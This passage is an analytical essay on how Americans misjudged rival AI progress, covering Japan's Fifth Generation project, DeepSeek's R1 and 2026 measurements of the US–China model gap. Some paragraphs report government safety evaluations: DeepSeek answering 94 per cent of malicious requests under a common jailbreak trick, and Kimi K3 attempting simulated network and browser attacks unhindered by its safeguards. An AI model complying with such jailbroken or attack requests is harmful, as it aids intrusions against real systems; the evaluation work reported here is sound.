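ICOT produced five models of its parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to IPSJ, the Information Processing Society of Japan.

Feigenbaum himself later evaluated the project with Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). They found that the machines had reached 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range, and that ICOT had created an excellent language for programming them, but that nobody had put the applications into use. The computer manufacturers became disenchanted because the project gave them few programs that customers found effective and because it relied on Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream.

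Japan's speed target was therefore reasonable. Its lower end was two-thirds of the speed achieved, and its upper end was almost seven times that speed. Kahn's draft plan of May 1983 had proposed that American logic machines reach 100 million inferences a second by 1990, so the Japanese machines were about as fast as DARPA had hoped its own would be. The American forecasters went wrong by assuming that whoever built such machines would dominate the computer industry.

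Japanese companies were interested in AI. In 1992, a panel led by Feigenbaum visited 19 sites for the report *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993). According to a 1994 Stanford University News Service article, he told a meeting that Japanese companies adopted expert systems "without endless analysis and discussion". They evidently wanted useful AI programs, but the project's special machines did not offer enough of them.

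In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) called the project a major success because it influenced Japanese software research and how governments organised joint research. He conceded that the planners had been too optimistic about speech processing, but argued that they had no real alternative to logic because neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were still "a good seven years away".

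### Why the forecast failed

Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated Japan's published goals as if they were capabilities. In 1983 Japan had a plan, a budget and an institute, but the machines and programs did not exist. A ten-year plan is good evidence of a government's goals but weak evidence that it will reach them, especially when success depends on discoveries nobody has made.

Japan's record in cars and memory chips was also a poor guide to the project's prospects. In those industries the products and buyers already existed, and Japanese companies won by making the products cheaply and reliably. Garvey notes that the Fifth Generation was the first of Japan's postwar national computing projects to centre on basic research. Its engineers had to invent a product and also find a use for it that people would pay for.

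Past AI forecasts were a reason for a lower estimate. In 1957 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In a 1983 review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that American AI researchers had said 25 years earlier that much the same abilities were nearly within reach.

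Strategic Computing had the same weakness. In 1984 two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as ready for use as DARPA's plan implied. Expert systems turned out to be among the programme's greatest disappointments, because researchers could not build one general system that combined the kinds of reasoning they needed.

Japan had based its project loosely on Feigenbaum's work. Because he overestimated what expert systems could do, he would have overestimated the American programme as well as the Japanese one. Part of his error about Japan therefore came from misjudging the technology, and he could have made that mistake whichever country he thought was ahead.

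Garvey instead explains the warnings about Japan as a way for AI researchers to raise money. The Pentagon had cut AI funding in the 1970s after researchers failed to keep their promises, so they could no longer raise money by promising intelligent machines. But they could warn that Japan would build them first. Feigenbaum had an interest in more funding, and DARPA had long supported his work. But he had paid for his own lecture tour, which suggests that he was also sincerely worried.

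### Whether Japan was racing

In a later article, Garvey argues that the Fifth Generation was never the economic threat that Americans described. It was open to foreigners, free from military influence and meant to serve the public, and it included no plans for commercial products. The planners also wanted to answer the accusation that Japan exploited foreign research without contributing any. Japan invited Britain to join the project, which a government trying to win a race would have had little reason to do.

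But Japan did expect to benefit. Creative Computing (1984) quoted planners who said the project would give their country "bargaining power", and Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes it as an effort to overtake the American computer industry. These motives do not contradict Garvey's account of how the project worked, since a country can want a stronger industry and still share its research, but they make it harder to say that Japan was not competing at all.

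Donahue also argues that "AI" meant different things in the two countries, and that American visitors did not recognise their own goals in the Japanese project. This may help explain why Cooper and Kahn thought Japan was on the wrong path. They may have been judging it partly by how well it served American aims.

### Whether the alarm did any good

The best defence of the alarm is that it led DARPA to fund useful research. Strategic Computing never produced the promised intelligent machines, and DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. But its speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their goals, the Navy got two working expert systems, and the programme showed that computers with very large numbers of processors were practical. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that one logistics program, DART, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify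 everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. They credit many programmes and companies besides Strategic Computing, and note that even some of Strategic Computing's supporters thought Japan had taken the wrong path before the United States responded. The lead would probably have survived without the alarm over Japan's project.

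The alarm also encouraged promises that researchers could not keep. Garvey quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money". By the late 1980s expert systems had disappointed their buyers, and enthusiasm for AI was collapsing again.

### A frontrunner that feared losing its lead

Kahn's phrase "last bastion" shows that he thought the United States led in AI, yet he and many others argued that Japan might soon take that lead. Leading did not make them complacent, because they had just watched American companies lose ground in cars and memory chips. Their case does not fit the simple hypothesis that frontrunners underestimate their rivals.

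Those losses gave Americans a reason to feel vulnerable that was independent of any estimate of Japanese AI, which makes the case a fairly good test of status distortion. But the losses were also evidence of Japanese engineers' skill, so it was reasonable to raise the estimate somewhat, as it was after Sputnik.

Battista and Cooper worked for the same government, so their country's standing cannot explain why they reached opposite conclusions. Battista reasoned from what had happened to other industries, while Cooper had looked at the project itself. Cooper's statements to Congress are also poor evidence of what he believed.

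## DeepSeek's R1 and American estimates of Chinese AI, 2023–2025

In 2023 and 2024 many Americans thought that Chinese AI companies, which were already releasing working models, were two or three years behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. American experts had made the opposite mistake in the 1980s, when they were alarmed by a Japanese computer project that was still only a plan.

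### How far behind Americans thought China was

In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an audience at Harvard that China was "a couple years behind", according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). He attributed the gap to American export controls, which had cut China off from the most advanced chips, and to a shortage of Chinese-language text for training. On 7 May 2024 he told Bloomberg that the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity", as Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024) report in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*. He again mentioned China's shortage of chips.

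Six months later Schmidt had reversed his view. At Harvard on 18 November 2024, he said that the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He and other experts had expected hardware restrictions to hold China back, and "it worked for a while", but Chinese firms had since managed to "assemble enough chips to pull it off". In a Bloomberg podcast about his new book, apparently from around the same time, he said he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind but "I'm now wrong". His reason was that Chinese developers had just released models, including one called Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*).

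If Schmidt was right that China was two to three years behind in May and level in November, its developers covered two and a half to three and a half years of American progress in six months, five to seven times the American pace. It is much more likely that he overestimated the gap in May, underestimated it in November, or both.

Schmidt thought the American lead was large, but he feared it would not last. In the October 2023 talk he also predicted that the Chinese were "going to win". Robert Kahn at DARPA had a similar fear forty years earlier, when he too believed the United States was ahead.

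### Why the lead looked safe

These estimates started from the amount of computing that AI needs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that models improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. American companies could buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford, while from October 2022 the US government restricted what Nvidia could sell to China. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the resulting conventional wisdom in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* as a belief in a decisive American advantage.

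That conclusion depended on how many good chips Chinese companies had. The 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China the H800 chip until the government banned it a year later, and in January 2025 Nvidia could still sell China the weaker H20. Companies could keep chips they had bought before a ban, and DeepSeek had kept some of Nvidia's more advanced ones, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025).

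### What R1 could do

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It is also open-weight, so anyone could download it and test what it could do.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a more conventional model released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without any worked solutions from people. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether the final answers were right. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

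The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was higher than those of 96 per cent of human competitors. It was less impressive at ordinary software work, solving 49.2 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports. Its developers wrote that it was not a huge improvement on V3 in this area. It couldn't use tools such as a calculator or a search engine.

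On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. CBS News reported that this took roughly $600 billion off the company's value, a record one-day loss for an American stock. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) put the loss across all American stocks at more than $1 trillion. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's arrival a "wake-up call". Prices partly recovered later that week.

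Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling", because AI companies normally spend any saving on training a better model.

### The cost of one training run

Much of the alarm came from an estimated training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated it from the 2.788 million H800 GPU hours used in V3's final training run, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes R1's additional training, which came later.

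Many people nevertheless read it as the cost of the whole effort. Atalan wrote that DeepSeek had released R1 "at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs". Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek* (2025) that the model seemed to have cost a fraction of what ChatGPT did, but added that the company might have spent more than it claimed.

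Amodei objected that people were comparing one Chinese training run with everything American companies had spent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few" tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost five to nine times as much as V3's final run. Comparing $5.6 million with "billions" implied a ratio of several hundred.

The cost of training a model of a given quality was also falling everywhere, by Amodei's guess about fourfold a year. A new model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three or four times less than Sonnet. V3 was weaker, which he counted as another factor of two, so he expected it to cost about eight times less. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, roughly what Sonnet cost, so on these numbers V3 was cheaper because it came later and was not quite as good.

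DeepSeek's total spending was much higher than $5.6 million. The company reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H800, worth around $1 billion, and its main training run used 2,048 of them, about 4 per cent. Amodei warned that the report might be wrong. He also ran a competing company and wanted stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's efficiency. But DeepSeek itself said that the $5.6 million excluded research costs.

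R1 may also have benefited from American spending. Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek did not add such data deliberately. In September 2026 US agencies warned that Chinese companies were copying American models by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. In *China's $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous*, the conservative columnist David Manney (2026) used the warning to question the cost figure. If DeepSeek did this, R1 would be no less capable, but it would be weaker evidence of how fast Chinese companies could advance on their own.

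### Why a public research programme came as a surprise

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said that DeepSeek had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. The Washington Times (2025) reported in July that DeepSeek had caught many national security officials and researchers off guard.

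In the week of the market fall, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sounded more doubtful than surprised. "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Newsio's *'Terrifying'* (2025) reports that he said "We got caught off guard" in December 2025 about a different Chinese advance, a six-nanometre chip that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had produced despite the export controls.

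The agencies could have learned about DeepSeek from public sources. The Chinese press had run admiring profiles of the company since 2023 that described its plans to build human-level AI and the size of its new office. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. DeepSeek's engineers had also published their main methods. The V3 report explains that the model's two central design features had already appeared in V2, and R1's training algorithm comes from a 2024 paper.

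The surprise came partly because intelligence agencies focus mostly on foreign governments and armed forces. Warner said that they had seriously expanded their spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the previous two to three years. DeepSeek looked like a hedge fund's side project. Analysts also had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before they could talk to American AI companies, where some people knew what to look for. Amodei writes that Anthropic took notice when V3 came out, a month before the market fell.

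The agencies may have known more than the politicians' surprise suggests. Their assessments remain classified, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. The Cipher Brief concedes that its list of missed signs relies on hindsight. A flattering profile of one of China's many startups is weak evidence of a coming breakthrough.

Analysts were short of evidence in the Cold War cases, but in the DeepSeek case the evidence was public, and the difficulty was knowing which of many companies and papers mattered.

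### From "years behind" to "caught up"

Within a week some commentators had swung to the other extreme. An article in The Cipher Brief asked how China had "caught up so quickly", and many people called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently.

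Specialists were more cautious. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations said that American companies were still ahead. Atalan of CSIS rejected the comparison with Sputnik because DeepSeek depended on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help. In March 2025 Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, wrote that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of "more than a year or two" (cited in Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*).

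Amodei wrote that V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, but was still clearly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in real-world coding. The research group Epoch AI later calculated an average gap of about seven months, which fits his range. The gap was probably shorter for R1, which Amodei thought gave similar results to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months before R1.

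These figures suggest that opinion moved too far, though most of the change was justified. In May 2024, Schmidt estimated the gap at 24 to 36 months. If the true gap in January 2025 was seven to ten months, a well-informed observer who had shared his view should have cut that estimate by 14 to 29 months. Someone who decided that China had caught up cut it by the full 24 to 36, so roughly three-fifths to four-fifths of the cut was justified. The new estimate was off by seven to ten months, compared with 14 to 29 for the old one.

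The reaction to the cost was much harder to justify. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December, with a sentence explaining what it left out. Share prices fell a month later, after R1 and its free app had made the company famous, though the figure had not changed. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not.

### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

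On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests American and Chinese models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every test and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model matched V3.1's performance at a 35 per cent lower average cost to the user.

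That December, CAISI published more detailed scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which is mainly about another Chinese model. The table shows some of them as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
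| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was fair for cybersecurity, where the best American scores were at least 30 points above V3.1's. But the gap was only about one point on general knowledge, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 by 11 points in mathematics. Trump had called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" eight months earlier, and both his description and Lutnick's left out a lot.

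The evaluation is a limited check on the January estimates. R1 was eight months old by then and GPT-5 was new, so R1's low scores overstate how far behind it had been on release. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI also did not test V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week. Scores also depend on how a test is run. CAISI's score for R1 on SWE-bench Verified was about half the score DeepSeek had published. A likely reason is that CAISI had the models work through tasks step by step as agents, and R1 was not built to use tools. The two scores for R1 differ by 24 points, twice the gap between V3.1 and the best American model on that test.

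CAISI also reported that, when prompted with a common trick for getting around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. This is a good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but it does not show how far behind the company was in capability.

### Complacency or an unforeseeable improvement

One explanation for the surprise is complacency. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on US–China AI competition, argues that some Americans had assumed China could imitate but not innovate, and that this gave policymakers and companies "a false sense of security". The missed signs fit this account, as does the fact that the frontrunner underestimated its rival.

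But some Americans who believed the United States was ahead noticed China's progress early. SemiAnalysis and Anthropic were following DeepSeek before most officials in Washington were, and Schmidt changed his mind about the American lead two months before R1's release. They knew the industry better.

The other explanation is that Chinese AI improved in ways few people could have predicted. Amodei's essay supports this explanation for R1. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was new in 2024, and companies were still spending very little on it. Raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time any company with a strong ordinary model could catch up cheaply. An outsider estimating the gap in May 2024 could hardly have known this, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September.

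This does not explain V3, the strong ordinary model that R1 needed. By Amodei's account V3 was roughly what the normal fall in costs would produce, given enough chips. A simple calculation shows what the earlier estimates assumed about those chips. Suppose that the computing needed for a given quality of model falls fourfold every year, that the leader's computing stays constant, and that both sides learn the same methods. A follower with $1/k$ of the leader's computing then trails by

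$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\log k}{\log 4}$$

A lag of 24 months requires the leader to have 16 times as much computing power, and a lag of 36 months requires 64 times as much. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which gives a lag of 6 to 9.5 months, close to his estimate of seven to ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei supplied both the inputs and the estimate, and the chip count is unconfirmed. Because American computing power was growing, the lag for any given shortage would be shorter than these figures, and a lag of two or three years would require an even larger shortage.

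On this reading, the main error was overestimating how much a real shortage of chips would slow Chinese AI. American forecasters made a similar mistake in the 1940s about the Soviet shortage of uranium. Pride in the American lead may have made the assumption about chips easier to accept, but someone with no stake in who was ahead could have made the same mistake by trusting the export controls to work as intended.

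## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026

Before R1, Americans mostly inferred China's position in AI from its shortage of chips. By 2026 several organisations were testing Chinese models directly, which should have left less room for assumptions about who was ahead. But after DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, there were three different estimates by 1 May of how far it trailed the best American models.

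The smallest estimate of the gap came from tests that DeepSeek had chosen. Using the scores in DeepSeek's technical report, CAISI (2026) calculated that DeepSeek's V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek reportedly put V4 three to six months behind the leading models. In its own tests, CAISI found V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

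DeepSeek had the most to gain from a small gap, yet it estimated a larger one than its benchmarks implied. This is some evidence against the idea that a follower will always exaggerate how well it is doing. The rest of the disagreement, with estimates ranging from two months to eight, comes from people counting different tasks.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, a technique for analysing exams that uses the record of who answered what correctly to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

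It first runs the models with the same limit on how much text they may process and the same software for carrying out actions. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it had set up V4 properly. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI then gives each model $i$ a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

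$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The formula makes two models easy to compare. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, so when two models attempt the same task its difficulty cancels out:

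$$\frac{\text{odds for model A}}{\text{odds for model B}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

CAISI reports capability in points, and every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before V4, has 1260 points and V4 has 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by $3^{460/200}$, or about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, so GPT-5.5 solves it $12.5/13.5$, or about 93 per cent, of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio between about 10 and 16.

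Finally, CAISI converts the gap in scores into a gap in time. It takes the models that outscored every earlier one from their own country, plots their scores against their release dates, and draws a straight trend line for each country. The American line reaches any given score about eight months before the Chinese one.

A gap in months therefore depends on both how fast American models are improving and how good the Chinese model is. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August 2025, American models gained roughly 54 points a month from then until GPT-5.5. If they had gained points twice as fast, the same 460-point shortfall would have equaled a gap of about four months, and V4 would have seemed closer to the frontier even though it was no better.

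### The tests behind the eight months

The table gives CAISI's scores for three of the models, as percentages, with the largest American lead first.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
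| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 35 points on the first three tests and 4 points on the other six. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated V4's score from only some of them. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, CAISI used unpublished tasks, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

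All three models score at least 92 per cent on the mathematics tests, so those tests can't show much of a gap. The software tests are more informative. V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, but falls far behind on PortBench.

V4 also beat the scores that NIST published for GPT-5 in December 2025 by 3 to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA, OTIS-AIME and SMT, though CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. Since CAISI still rates the two models as equals, weak results on other tests must have lowered V4's overall score a great deal. If the overall score used only the nine tests in the table, the three tests with large gaps would carry half of the total weight, because domains are weighted equally.

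The odds ratio of 12.5 is larger than these percentages suggest because a test's average mixes easy and hard tasks, which hides part of the difference. On PortBench, for instance, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about 4.5 times V4's. Suppose a test has three tasks, which V4 solves 98, 50 and 2 per cent of the time. A model with 12.5 times V4's odds on each task would solve them 99.8, 93 and 20 per cent of the time. The two models would average 50 and 71 per cent, and the odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only 2.4.

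### Whether CAISI chose its tests fairly

It is reasonable to question CAISI's neutrality, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates" (NIST, 2025). In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter gave two possible explanations for the V4 result. DeepSeek might have tuned V4 for public tests, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks, or the US government might simply have found that American models win on tests only the US government can run. The commenter preferred the first explanation but would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite result, because small mistakes in running such tests can favour one side.

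CAISI defends its choice of tests by saying that it committed to them in advance, not after seeing the results. It therefore could not drop a test because V4 had done well on it, and it kept six on which V4 came close to GPT-5.5. But an evaluator that commits in advance can still choose subjects in which it expects its own side to be strong.

PortBench is also secret for a good reason, since developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, but outsiders can't check the tasks either. ARC-AGI-2 is the better answer to the critics because the US government did not write it, and V4 trailed by 33 points there too. Epoch AI, a research group outside government, also points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. On balance the first reading fits better, but only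 an evaluator with no stake in the outcome could settle how far the gap exceeded two months.

### Percentages and months

Stanford University's AI Index put the gap in score between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Both figures can be true, because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up.

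Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 about 158, a 5 per cent gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. At that pace, a gap of 2.7 per cent on Epoch's scale would equal more than four months of progress. Stanford's percentage can't be converted to months this way unless it uses the same scale.

The percentage gap between two models also depends on where the scale starts. V4 scores 37 per cent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 20 per cent without changing any model's chance of solving any task.

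Epoch measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. The seven-month average uses data ending in December 2025, so it does not include V4.

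Epoch's later analysis covers January to May 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comes close to a comparison between the two countries. The open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. For this estimate, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

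The choice of rule for deciding a near-tie therefore changed the estimated gap by two months, about as much as the whole gap on the tests DeepSeek selected. Epoch's data listed V4 without an index score, so there is no Epoch figure to compare directly with CAISI's eight months.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The gap between developers' tests and independent ones appeared again in June, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in the previous two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of the six-month-old GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 solved 42 per cent of PortBench, against 60 per cent for Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai named.

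On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The estimated gap fell from eight months to six between the two reports, eight weeks apart. Some of that improvement may come from a change in tests, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 had done badly.

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 drew a much stronger reaction. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as being at a crossroads. A week later ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the American lead at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In September ABC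 News ran a headline that China was closing the technology gap.

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared K3 with American models on two indexes a day after its release. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 ranked third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch's index, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

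The two indexes weight benchmarks differently. Agent work and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and K3 did poorly on some of the hardest mathematics, where it was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was even more favourable to K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity.

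The timing of the comparison also made K3 look better. On the day a Chinese model comes out, the gap is as small as it will get until the next one, and it grows whenever an American company releases something better. Epoch's daily average includes the time between releases, while news stories about a new model usually report the gap at its smallest.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for K3 from British and American government testers. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 was unable to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the best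 American models did so in 20 on average.

These results are weak evidence of whether K3 had nearly caught up in general, because the testers looked only at cyber skills. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers' overall cyber score for K3 had a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 was not weak in absolute terms, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

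The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why K3 might do well on ordinary tests and badly on these hacking tests. If Moonshot had trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, K3 would have missed their more advanced hacking skills, because Anthropic blocks such requests. The testers had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

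This explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.2 does not fit it well. If copying left Chinese models especially weak in cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 should have lagged further there than in overall ability. Instead, it was six months behind overall but matched the cyber skills of Opus 4.6, a model only four months old. It still scored far below the American frontier on the Chrome test, with 21 per cent against 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A four-month lag can coincide with a gap this large when American models have just improved quickly.

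### Unreleased models and guesses about computing power

Most of these measurements compare models that the public can use. Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small because leading closed companies do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety or competition. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of a restricted programme, but its employees had been able to use a version since 24 February, six weeks earlier.

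scaling01 distinguishes two questions that people often merge. One is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Mythos Preview does not affect the answer for K3, because K3 was nowhere near it. The other is how long China will need to match the best American model that exists. By extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. K3 was thus about 5 months behind by the first definition, and the Chinese frontier about 11 months behind by the second.

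The second figure is a forecast that assumes progress continues in a straight line. It also relies on an index score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index. Chinese companies may hold back models too, so outsiders cannot be sure that the hidden part of the gap favours the United States. However, scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing at American companies adds about a month to the gap.

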